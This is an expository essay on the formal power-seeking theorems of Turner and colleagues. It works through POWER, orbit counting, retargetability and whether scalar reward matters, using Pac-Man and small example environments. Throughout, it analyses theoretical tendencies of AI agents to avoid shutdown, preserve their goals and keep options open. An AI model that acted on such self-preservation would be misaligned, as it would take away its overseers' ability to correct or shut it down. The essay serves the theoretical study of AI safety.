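# Do the formal power-seeking theorems depend on agents maximizing a single scalar reward?

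## The question and the concepts it needs

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents that act to obtain reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the central ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; later authors usually cite the 2021 version). Roughly, the theorems show that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals it could be given make avoiding shutdown and keeping a range of options open optimal. This is a problem for plans that rely on switching off a misbehaving AI system.

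In these theorems, a goal is a rule that assigns one number to each state of the world, and the agent maximizes that number. One might think the theorems depend on using a single number, because an agent that maximizes one quantity has nothing to hold it back, whereas an agent with several objectives has to balance them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the first part of this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*, where they call unrestricted maximization of a single reward "inherently dangerous" and argue for building AI on several rewards at once. They were responding to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence.

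Vamplew and colleagues do not discuss the theorems, so the second half, that several objectives would let an agent escape them, goes beyond what they argue. It also conflates the claim that the proofs do not cover agents with several objectives with the claim that such agents do not tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues proved sufficient conditions for power-seeking, so an agent that does not meet those conditions might still seek power for another reason.

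People propose building agents with separate rewards for separate aspects of good behaviour. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the hope that such agents may behave in ways that are hard or impossible to get from a single scalar reward.

### States, policies and rewards

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

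A policy is a rule that picks an action for the agent in every state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later reward counts. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so one point per step forever adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, and to 2 when $\gamma = 0.5$. The value of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from following it, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

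A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. Turner and colleagues use terminal states to represent both shutdown and death in a video game. The two are formally the same because the agent can do nothing further after either.

Turner and colleagues begin with a process that has no reward function. They hold this environment fixed, vary the reward function, and look at how optimal behaviour changes. Without this step, "most goals" would have no definite meaning.

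### Two different things called a vector

Turner and colleagues write the reward function as a column vector $\mathbf{r} \in \mathbb{R}^{|\mathcal{S}|}$, with "one entry per state". The reward is still scalar, meaning one real number per state, because the vector only lists those numbers. A world with a million states gives a list with a million entries. Despite the notation, the theorems do not cover vector rewards, which assign several numbers to each state.

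A vector-valued reward gives each state several numbers, one for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) define it in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* as a function $\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$, where $d \geq 2$ is the number of objectives. (They attach the reward to a step from one state to another instead of to a state, which doesn't matter here.) Turner's reward vector has one entry for each state, not one for each objective.

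In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can end in one of three terminal states: a ghost kills him, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. The second row of numbers below is invented to show the difference.

| | Ghost | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Vector-valued reward, two objectives | (10, 1) | (5, 8) | (0, 3) |

Suppose that Pac-Man starts in a state with zero reward, reaches any of the three outcomes in one step and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Turner and colleagues calculate a policy's value by multiplying each state's reward by the discounted time the policy spends there, then adding up the results. The list of these discounted times is the policy's visit distribution. Going to the cherry means one step at the start and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ discounted steps at the cherry. With the scalar reward, this policy has a value of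 $1 \times 0 + 9 \times 5 = 45$. Going to the ghost has a value of 90, and going to the apple has a value of 0. Any two policies can be compared because each one's value is a single number.

With two objectives, the same calculation gives the ghost (90, 9), the cherry (45, 72) and the apple (0, 27). The cherry beats the apple on both objectives. The ghost beats the cherry on the first but loses to it on the second, and the rewards alone don't determine which is better. Hayes and colleagues describe this as vector values giving only a partial ordering of policies. A scalarization, a rule that turns the several numbers into one, restores a full ordering. Adding the numbers, for example, puts the cherry first with 117, ahead of the ghost with 99 and the apple with 27. Hayes and colleagues accept that such a rule reduces the problem to one with a single objective, but they deny that choosing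 a rule is always possible, feasible or desirable.

A reward function can reflect many goals and still be scalar rather than vector-valued. For example, a function that rewards cherries, apples, speed and politeness is scalar if the designer weighs them in advance and combines them into one number for each state.

The confusion is likely to get worse, because reward vectors with one entry per objective are now common in work on language models. Standard training on human feedback gives a model's output a single score, but *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses a column $[r_1, \ldots, r_n]$ with one entry per objective, which looks just like Turner's $\mathbf{r}$.

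Vamplew and colleagues correctly point out that scalar reward is the special case of vector-valued reward in which the vector has one component. This alone doesn't settle whether a theorem about scalar reward extends to vector-valued reward, so the proof has to be checked.

### Instrumental convergence

The theorems are an attempt to formalize an older idea. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including self-protection and resource acquisition. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is turned off, so it rates being off as a very bad outcome and will try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

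Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one example. If an agent's goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can help achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent has a reason to preserve its present goals, because it is more likely to act on them in the future if it still has them.

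Bostrom's formulation doesn't mention a scalar reward. "A wide range of final goals" could include goals with several parts that the agent never adds up into a single number.

Omohundro argues for a single number rather than assuming one. He gives the robot a second game, checkers, and asks how it should weigh the two. He answers that it needs a utility function, which assigns a real number to every outcome, because an agent that does not behave as if it had one is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Whether this argument works is a separate, large question. Vamplew and colleagues cite Omohundro for the view that *single* rewards are the dangerous kind, but his argument makes him a slightly odd authority for it. He told his audience that he did not care what the goal was or what machinery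 pursued it, and he expected the robot with two games to develop the same drives as the robot with one.

The informal thesis lacks any account of how wide a "wide range" is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents the work of Turner and colleagues as the formal statement of the thesis. They measure a state's power, roughly, by how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) aims for a version more precise than Omohundro's or Bostrom's but more general than the theorems from reinforcement learning.

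### Counting in Pac-Man

The three-outcome game is enough to show the core of the formal argument. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in all six possible ways.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
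| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

In two of the six, Pac-Man does best by running into the ghost. In the other four, the best outcome is a fruit, and he has to stay alive to reach it.

The two-to-one ratio holds for any three different utilities, not just 10, 5 and 0. In any assignment that ranks the ghost highest, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's puts that fruit on top instead. So each assignment that favours death yields two that favour survival, and different starting assignments never yield the same one. With more outcomes, the ratio gets more lopsided. If there were a thousand, all with different utilities, and only one was death, then death would be best in one of every thousand assignments. Turner and colleagues note that in the actual game, a player who avoids immediate death has thousands of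 long-run possibilities.

Turner and Tadepalli call the set of six the orbit of the original assignment. An objective's orbit contains every version of it made by permuting which outcomes get which values, and "most" objectives means most members of each orbit. This is a count, not the probability that a developer would choose such an objective, and Turner and colleagues say explicitly that some members of an orbit may be more likely to be chosen than others. Developers try to write down something good rather than shuffle utilities at random, though Turner and colleagues reply that an objective that avoids bad power-seeking may still be hard to write down. The count also does not rule out agents that prefer to die, two of which are in the table.

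### What the count uses

If power-seeking is favored because the reward is a scalar, we should be able to find the step in the argument that depends on it. The table uses three separate ingredients, and an agent could lack any one of them while keeping the other two.

The Pac-Man count uses the numbers only to decide which outcome comes first, so a ranking would work equally well. The full theorems also need numbers that can be added, because the agent sums its rewards over time. If each outcome has a pair of numbers, there may be no best outcome to write in the last column, so we have to specify what the agent does in that case before we can count anything.

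Whether it needs a maximizer is a separate question. The table assumes that Pac-Man always takes the best outcome, but Turner and Tadepalli claim that the tendency is "not unique to reward maximizers". One of their examples is an agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random, and it survives two times in three. Debates about scalar reward often overlook this question because they usually target something like Vamplew and colleagues' "unrestricted maximisation of a single reward", which combines three separate features. An agent could maximize a combination of five objectives without restriction, or pursue a single objective only until it has enough.

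Finally, the argument needs the outcomes to be interchangeable. Every row of the table reshuffles the utilities in the first, and the count treats all six rows as legitimate objectives. Suppose the designers fix the ghost's utility at 10 and allow only the 5 and the 0 to move. Two rows remain, and the ghost is best in both, so the tendency to survive disappears even though the agent still maximizes a scalar reward. So if an agent with several objectives accepts shutdown, one should check whether having several objectives caused this or whether one of them was a fixed reward for shutting down.

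## What the optimal-policy theorems assume

In the Pac-Man count, each option is a single state that the player reaches and never leaves. In most environments, an agent passes through some states once, returns to others and collects reward along the way, so counting what is optimal for most rewards requires a broader definition of an option. Turner and colleagues give such a definition and prove their results about options in that sense.

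Their running example is an environment with eight states, which is easier to follow with simpler labels than theirs. The agent begins at Start and has three moves:

- to the terminal state $\varnothing$;
- left to $A_0$, and from there to $A_1$ or $A_2$. It can stay at $A_1$ or step across to $A_2$, but from $A_2$ it has to go straight back;
- right to $B_0$, and from there to $B_1$ or $B_2$. It can stay at either one and cross between them.

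The right side matches the left, except that the agent can stay at $B_2$ but not at $A_2$. Going right therefore seems to keep more options open, and the theorems are meant to make that precise.

### Options as time spent in states

An option, in this theory, is a policy's visit distribution, the list of discounted times from the Pac-Man example. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

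where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state it starts from, $s_t$ the state at time $t$, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ a list with a 1 in the entry for that state and 0 everywhere else. The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so policies differ only in how they divide up the same total amount of time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is 10.

| Starting state | What the agent does | Discounted time in each state, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
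|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | Stays | 10 at $\varnothing$ |
| $A_1$ | Stays | 10 at $A_1$ |
| $A_1$ | Alternates | 5.26 at $A_1$, 4.74 at $A_2$ |
| $B_1$ | Stays | 10 at $B_1$ |
| $B_1$ | Alternates | 5.26 at $B_1$, 4.74 at $B_2$ |
| $B_1$ | Crosses and stays | 1 at $B_1$, 9 at $B_2$ |

In this notation, a policy's value is the product $V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf{r}$. If the reward is 2 at $A_1$ and 6 at $A_2$, the value of staying at $A_1$ is $10 \times 2 = 20$ and the value of alternating is $5.26 \times 2 + 4.74 \times 6 \approx 39$. The optimal value is the largest such product, $V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\mathbf{f}} \mathbf{f}(\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf{r}$. This step relies on the reward being scalar, because each product is then a single number, and a finite set of numbers always has a largest member.

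Some options never matter. Alternating between $B_1$ and $B_2$ is a weighted average of staying at $B_1$ and crossing over to stay at $B_2$, so its value always lies between theirs and it is never strictly the best. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if it is strictly the best for at least one reward function at some discount rate. Alternating on the left side qualifies, because it is the only way to keep collecting reward at $A_2$. (This differs from being Pareto-undominated, which compares options across several objectives. Non-domination compares them across all possible scalar rewards.)

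### POWER

Average optimal value would be a natural measure of how much an agent can achieve from a state. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to it. They subtract the reward of the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and they rescale the rest, because total value usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The result is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

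where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions whose values stay within some bounds. After the current step, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ units of discounted time remain. Dividing by that amount turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose that $\mathcal{D}$ draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. At $\varnothing$ the agent receives the same reward at every later step, and the average draw is $1/2$, so $\varnothing$ has a POWER of $1/2$. At $B_1$ the agent can spend every later step in whichever of $B_1$ and $B_2$ has the higher reward. The chance that two draws both fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the POWER of $B_1$ is the average of the larger draw, $\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = 2/3$. In general, if the agent can reach any of $n$ states in one step and stay there, its current state has a POWER of $n/(n+1)$.

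The POWER of $A_1$ falls in between. When $A_2$ has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step, and the POWER of $A_1$ is $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$, or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. Moves that the agent can undo change its POWER little. Turner and colleagues show that if the agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$. Shutdown can change POWER a lot because the agent can't reverse it.

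The ranking depends on $\mathcal{D}$, though. If the reward is certain to be 1 at $\varnothing$ and 0 everywhere else, then $\varnothing$ has POWER 1 and $B_1$ has POWER 0. A general claim that $B_1$ has more POWER than $\varnothing$ therefore has to cover many distributions.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues make such claims by counting within orbits, as in the Pac-Man table, but they permute the rewards of all states, not just the final outcomes. In the eight-state example, a reward function with eight different values has an orbit of $8! = 40{,}320$ members. A function with reward 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight.

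They permute whole distributions in the same way. A quantity $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ for most distributions, written $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$, if in every orbit

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\} \;\geq\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}.$$

This definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because ties count for neither side and an even split satisfies it. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies it trivially, since its orbit has one member and all options tie. Each result therefore has a second part, which gives conditions under which the reverse inequality does *not* hold for most distributions in this sense, so at least one orbit has a strict majority.

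If $\mathcal{D}$ draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves $\mathcal{D}$ unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The inequality then holds for $\mathcal{D}$ itself, not just for most members of its orbit.

### More options, more POWER

A set of options contains a copy of another if some permutation $\phi$ of the states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The permutation must also be its own inverse, so it only swaps states in pairs or leaves them where they are. In the example, $\phi$ swaps $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_2$. It turns staying at $A_1$ into staying at $B_1$, and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. The options at $B_1$ therefore contain a copy of the options at $A_1$, plus the option of crossing over to stay at $B_2$.

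Write $\mathcal{F}(s)$ for the options at state $s$ and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s)$ for the non-dominated ones. **Proposition 6.6** is then as follows. If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s')$, then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma) \quad \text{for every } \gamma \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If $s$ also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse does not hold for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

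The proof pairs each distribution that goes against the claim with one that supports it. Suppose that $A_1$ has more POWER than $B_1$ under $\mathcal{D}$, and write $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution after the swap. Leaving out $\gamma$,

$$\text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(A_1) \;\leq\; \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(B_1) \;<\; \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(A_1) \;\leq\; \text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(B_1).$$

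The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption. The inequality on the right holds because each option at $A_1$ has a counterpart at $B_1$ that is worth just as much once the rewards are swapped too, and an extra option can't lower the maximum. The inequality on the left is the same fact applied to $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$, since swapping twice restores the original distribution. This is why $\phi$ has to be its own inverse. Together, the inequalities show that $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ favours $B_1$. Different distributions stay different after the swap, so at least as many members of the orbit favour $B_1$ as favour $A_1$.

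The swap only moves rewards between states, and it would work on anything one could attach to a state. The scalar reward matters for the maximum and the inequalities, which require little more than that options have comparable values. Turner and colleagues prove the underlying lemma for any increasing function of the optimal value, so averaging the cube of that value would lead to the same conclusion.

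A made-up example suggests that the majority can be narrow. Two of the eight states have a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, which gives an orbit of 28 reward functions. For each function, we check whether $A_1$ or $B_1$ has more POWER at some $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

| Where the two rewards are | Number of cases | Which has more POWER |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 1 | $A_1$ |
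| One of $A_1$, $A_2$ and one of Start, $\varnothing$, $A_0$, $B_0$ | 8 | $A_1$ |
| $B_1$ and $B_2$ | 1 | $B_1$ |
| One of $B_1$, $B_2$ and one of Start, $\varnothing$, $A_0$, $B_0$ | 8 | $B_1$ |
| $A_2$ and one of $B_1$, $B_2$ | 2 | $B_1$ |
| $A_1$ and one of $B_1$, $B_2$ | 2 | Equal |
| Two of Start, $\varnothing$, $A_0$, $B_0$ | 6 | Equal |

$B_1$ wins 11 to 9, with 8 ties. The whole margin comes from the two cases with a reward at $A_2$, where the agent on the left can collect that reward only every other step. With a single reward of 1, the score is 2 to 2, and the first part of the proposition still holds.

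The comparisons are also pairwise. Proposition 6.6 puts $\varnothing$ below $A_1$ for most distributions, and $A_1$ below $B_1$ for most distributions. Turner and colleagues point out that the full ordering of all three need not hold for most distributions, because the orbit members that support one comparison may not support the other.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.6 compares states, but what an agent does depends on which actions are optimal. **Proposition 6.9** covers actions. Take a state $s$ with actions $a$ and $a'$, and suppose that the options open to an agent that takes $a$ at $s$ contain a copy of the options open to one that takes $a'$. Two conclusions follow, each with a condition of its own:

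- If the agent can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions: $\mathbb{E}[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)] \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{E}[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)]$, where $s_a$ and $s_{a'}$ are the states that follow.
- If the agent can get from $s$ to the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking those actions (or others with identical effects), then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions: $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$.

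$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ has an optimal policy that takes $a$ at $s$. For one known reward function, it is 1 or 0. The condition in the second bullet is there because an optimal action has to do at least as well as every alternative, including third options such as $\varnothing$, so the swap must not change the value of those alternatives.

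Going left from Start gives the agent four options, and going right gives it six. Swapping $A_0$ with $B_0$, and likewise the other two pairs, turns the four left options into four of the right options. The other two right options both end with the agent staying at $B_2$, and the one that goes there directly is strictly the best for some reward functions. So the reverse inequalities fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, going right has no such advantage, because the agent considers only the next state's reward, and $A_0$ and $B_0$ are equally likely to have the higher reward if all rewards come from the same distribution.

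Turner gives a more everyday example on the podcast AXRP. Before going shopping, you can phone a friend and ask for a lift, or phone the same friend and say you never want to speak again. The second call rules out lifts from that friend and changes nothing else, so anything you can do after it you could also do after the first.

Real environments rarely have the symmetries behind Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, which Turner and colleagues describe as "hard-to-satisfy". On AXRP, Turner calls the condition in 6.9 "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". The symmetry has to be exact, down to the step at which the agent arrives in each state.

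The match fails easily, as shutdown in the running example shows. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that goes straight to $\varnothing$ spends 9 units of discounted time there. An agent that goes right must pass through $B_0$ first, so it can spend at most 8.1 units in any one state after Start. Permuting the states cannot change the 9 to 8.1, so Proposition 6.9 does not show that going right is optimal more often than shutting down, even though the right side has two places to settle and $\varnothing$ is only one.

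### Where the agent ends up

Turner and colleagues avoid the timing problem by having the agent maximize only its average reward over an unlimited future, so what happens before it settles into its final pattern of behaviour makes no difference. They describe each pattern by the share of time the agent spends in each state, $\mathbf{d} = \lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$, and call this a recurrent state distribution. Staying at $B_1$ gives a share of 1 to $B_1$, and alternating on the left gives half to $A_1$ and half to $A_2$. The average reward is $\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, which is again a single number.

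**Theorem 6.13** compares two sets of these patterns, $X$ and $X'$, that the agent can reach from the same state. Suppose that $X$ contains a copy of $X'$, and that the patterns in the two sets have no states in common with any other non-dominated pattern. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(X, \text{average}) \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(X', \text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some pattern in the set has the highest average reward. If $X$ has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse does not hold. The theorem applies to the right and left sides of the example. It would still apply if ten more states stood between Start and $B_0$, a change that would break the match Proposition 6.9 needs.

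**Corollary 6.14** is the result about shutdown. Let $s_x$ and $s'$ be two different states that the agent can reach from $s$ and then stay in for good. For most distributions, the set of all long-run patterns other than staying at $s_x$ is at least as likely to contain an optimal one as staying at $s_x$ is to be optimal:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{RSD}(s) \setminus \{\mathbf{e}_{s_x}\}, \text{average}) \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\{\mathbf{e}_{s_x}\}, \text{average}).$$

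$\text{RSD}(s)$ is the set of all recurrent state distributions available from $s$. If the agent has a third state to stay in, the reverse does not hold. The symmetry requirement is easy to meet here because swapping $s_x$ with $s'$ is enough, and no recurrent state distributions lie outside the two sets to interfere.

Another added illustration uses the eight reward functions that give 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere. Staying at $\varnothing$ is the only way to maximize average reward in one of them, where the reward is at $\varnothing$. Some other pattern is better in the four with the reward at $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ or $B_2$. In the other three, the reward is at Start, $A_0$ or $B_0$, which the agent always leaves behind, so every pattern has an average reward of 0.

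The count is the same for $B_1$, where one reward function makes staying best and four favour something else. The corollary doesn't single out shutdown. An agent that maximizes average reward tends not to end up in any *particular* state where it could stay. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can stand idle in the middle of a room. It tends not to stay there, but it may well pass through. It can't pass through a terminal state such as shutdown, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to enter that state at all.

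How the modeller divides the world into states also matters. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, each game-over screen shows how the board looked at the end, so a player who survives longer has many final states to choose from. Turner says on the AXRP podcast that if every game ended on the same blank screen, agents that maximize average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive. He agrees with the interviewer that such far-sighted agents are then a poor model of how a smart agent would act, and suggests looking at agents that discount the future a little.

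The 2021 theorems don't fully cover discount rates just below 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so at rates close enough to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave to future work how what is optimal for average reward relates to what is optimal at those rates.

### More POWER but less often optimal

Turner and colleagues show in **Proposition B.1** that an action can seek more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Their theorems are therefore not true by definition, even though they define POWER through optimal value and then find that optimal agents seek it. In their counterexample, with uniform rewards and $\gamma = 1$, going north leads to a state with a POWER of $3/4$ and is optimal with probability $1/3$, while going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of $2/3$ and is optimal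 with probability $2/3$.

A small made-up map gives the same four numbers. The agent can stay at $X$, $Y$ or $Z$. It can go from the start to $X$ or $Y$, from $X$ to $Y$, and from $Y$ to $Z$, but never back. An agent at $X$ can end up in any of the three places, and the highest of their three uniformly drawn rewards averages $3/4$. An agent at $Y$ can end up only in $Y$ or $Z$, for an average of $2/3$. But $X$ is the best place only one time in three. Whenever $Y$ or $Z$ is better, the agent should go directly to $Y$, because going through $X$ wastes a step on a lower reward.

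POWER is a mean over reward functions, so a few reward functions under which a state is very valuable can raise its POWER a lot. The probability that an action is optimal depends on how many reward functions make it optimal, not on how much better it is than the alternatives.

The same environment shows that an action can *tend* to seek more POWER across orbits without tending to be optimal. So Proposition 6.9 needs separate conditions for its two conclusions, and Corollary 6.14, which is about optimality, does not follow from the low POWER of terminal states alone.

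### Every permutation counts equally

The results hold in every orbit, and a distribution can put all its probability on one reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore say that their key results apply to individual reward functions, even when the agent's goal is known. This is correct but easy to misread. If the designers know that the reward is 1 at $\varnothing$ and 0 everywhere else, the agent's optimal policy is to shut down at once, and no theorem contradicts that. The theorems show that at least as many permutations of this reward function favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutting down.

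Using this count to predict a real agent's behavior requires a view on which reward function in the orbit its designers are likely to choose. The count weights them all equally, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the conditions hold, but the designers' intentions are prior information.

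Their reply that a safe objective may still be hard to write down is plausible, but it is a claim about designers, and counting permutations can't establish it. Most permutations of a sensible reward function are scrambled versions that nobody would write down, especially if the original depends on a few features of each state. The majority in an orbit could consist almost entirely of these.

Turner is less careful on this point in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He takes his theorems to suggest that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Inferring a probability from a count of goals requires the equal weighting that the footnote warned about. On AXRP he is more cautious and says that the 2021 paper by itself should not significantly change our view of real-world risk. He bases this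 on other assumptions in the paper, chiefly that the agent is optimal and sees everything.

### What each result uses

All four results assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. They also assume that the reward is one number per state, that the agent's behaviour is exactly optimal, and that the permutation behind each copy is its own inverse. The results differ in their other assumptions.

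| Result | What it compares | Where the copy must exist | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | Between the options at each state, with exact timing | Any, from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | POWER and optimality of two actions | Between the options after each action, with exact timing | Any, from 0 to 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | Two sets of long-run patterns | Between the two sets, which share no states with other non-dominated patterns | Average reward only |
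| Corollary 6.14 | Staying in one state against all other long-run patterns | Between two states where the agent can stay | Average reward only |

The theorems allow chance events, but Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can break the similarity that Theorem 6.13 requires. They hope for later results about sets that are "almost similar". Turner said on the AXRP podcast that he suspects changing one probability by 0.0001 should not destroy the conclusion, but the paper does not prove this.

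The theorems depend on attaching the reward to states. Turner notes on AXRP that if a utility function can instead assign a different number to every complete history of actions and observations, then in deterministic environments just as many objectives favour going left as going right in every situation, and the power-seeking tendency disappears. The objective is still scalar, so an agent that maximizes a single number can fall outside the theorems because of what that number is attached to.

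Exact optimality is the least realistic of the assumptions, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They observe that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their formal example is an environment with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. One state leads to two outcomes, each reachable through half of the actions. Another leads to three outcomes, but two of these can each be reached by only one action. For most distributions, POWER is at least as high at the state with three outcomes, although an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two. If POWER counts only the policies that the agent has learned, the state with two outcomes has higher POWER.

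## Retargetability: the version without optimality

Exact optimality is unnecessary. One clue, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, is that agents that choose as badly as possible also tend to survive. Suppose Pac-Man always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, two give the ghost the lowest. Pac-Man dies in those two and eats a fruit in the other four, so he survives as often as a maximizer does. The rates match because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative.

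We can redirect both agents by rearranging their utilities. If either one is heading for the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's sends it to the cherry instead. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property retargetable. In a post summarizing their paper, Turner writes that the original results depend on retargetability, not on optimality itself.

### From one permutation to many

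Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. In Pac-Man, $A$ contains only the ghost, and $B$ contains the cherry and the apple. The input that steers the agent, such as its utility function, is $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the set of inputs under consideration. $f(A \mid \theta)$ is usually the probability that the agent chooses something in $A$ when its input is $\theta$.

**Definition 3.3** says that $f$ is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

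$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\implies\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

So whenever the agent favours $A$, applying $\phi$ to its input makes it favour $B$. Because $\phi$ never sends two different inputs to the same input, in each orbit at least half of the inputs that make the agent favour either set make it favour $B$. Unlike the permutations behind the 2021 theorems, $\phi$ doesn't have to be its own inverse.

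The input doesn't have to be a utility function either. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and to a fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number sends the agent to a fruit instead of the ghost, so this agent is retargetable even though it assigns no value to any outcome.

In Pac-Man, two different swaps save him, which suggests that survival should win by two to one. **Definition 3.5** covers such cases. It says that $f$ is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for each orbit, there are permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions:

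- Each $\phi_i$ turns every input that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$.
- The new inputs all belong to $\Theta$.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new input, even when they start from different ones.

**Theorem 3.6** then implies that in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many inputs favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove this, suppose that $k$ inputs in an orbit favour $A$. Each of the $n$ permutations sends them to $k$ distinct inputs that favour $B$. By the third condition, these $n$ groups don't overlap, so at least $n \times k$ inputs favour $B$.

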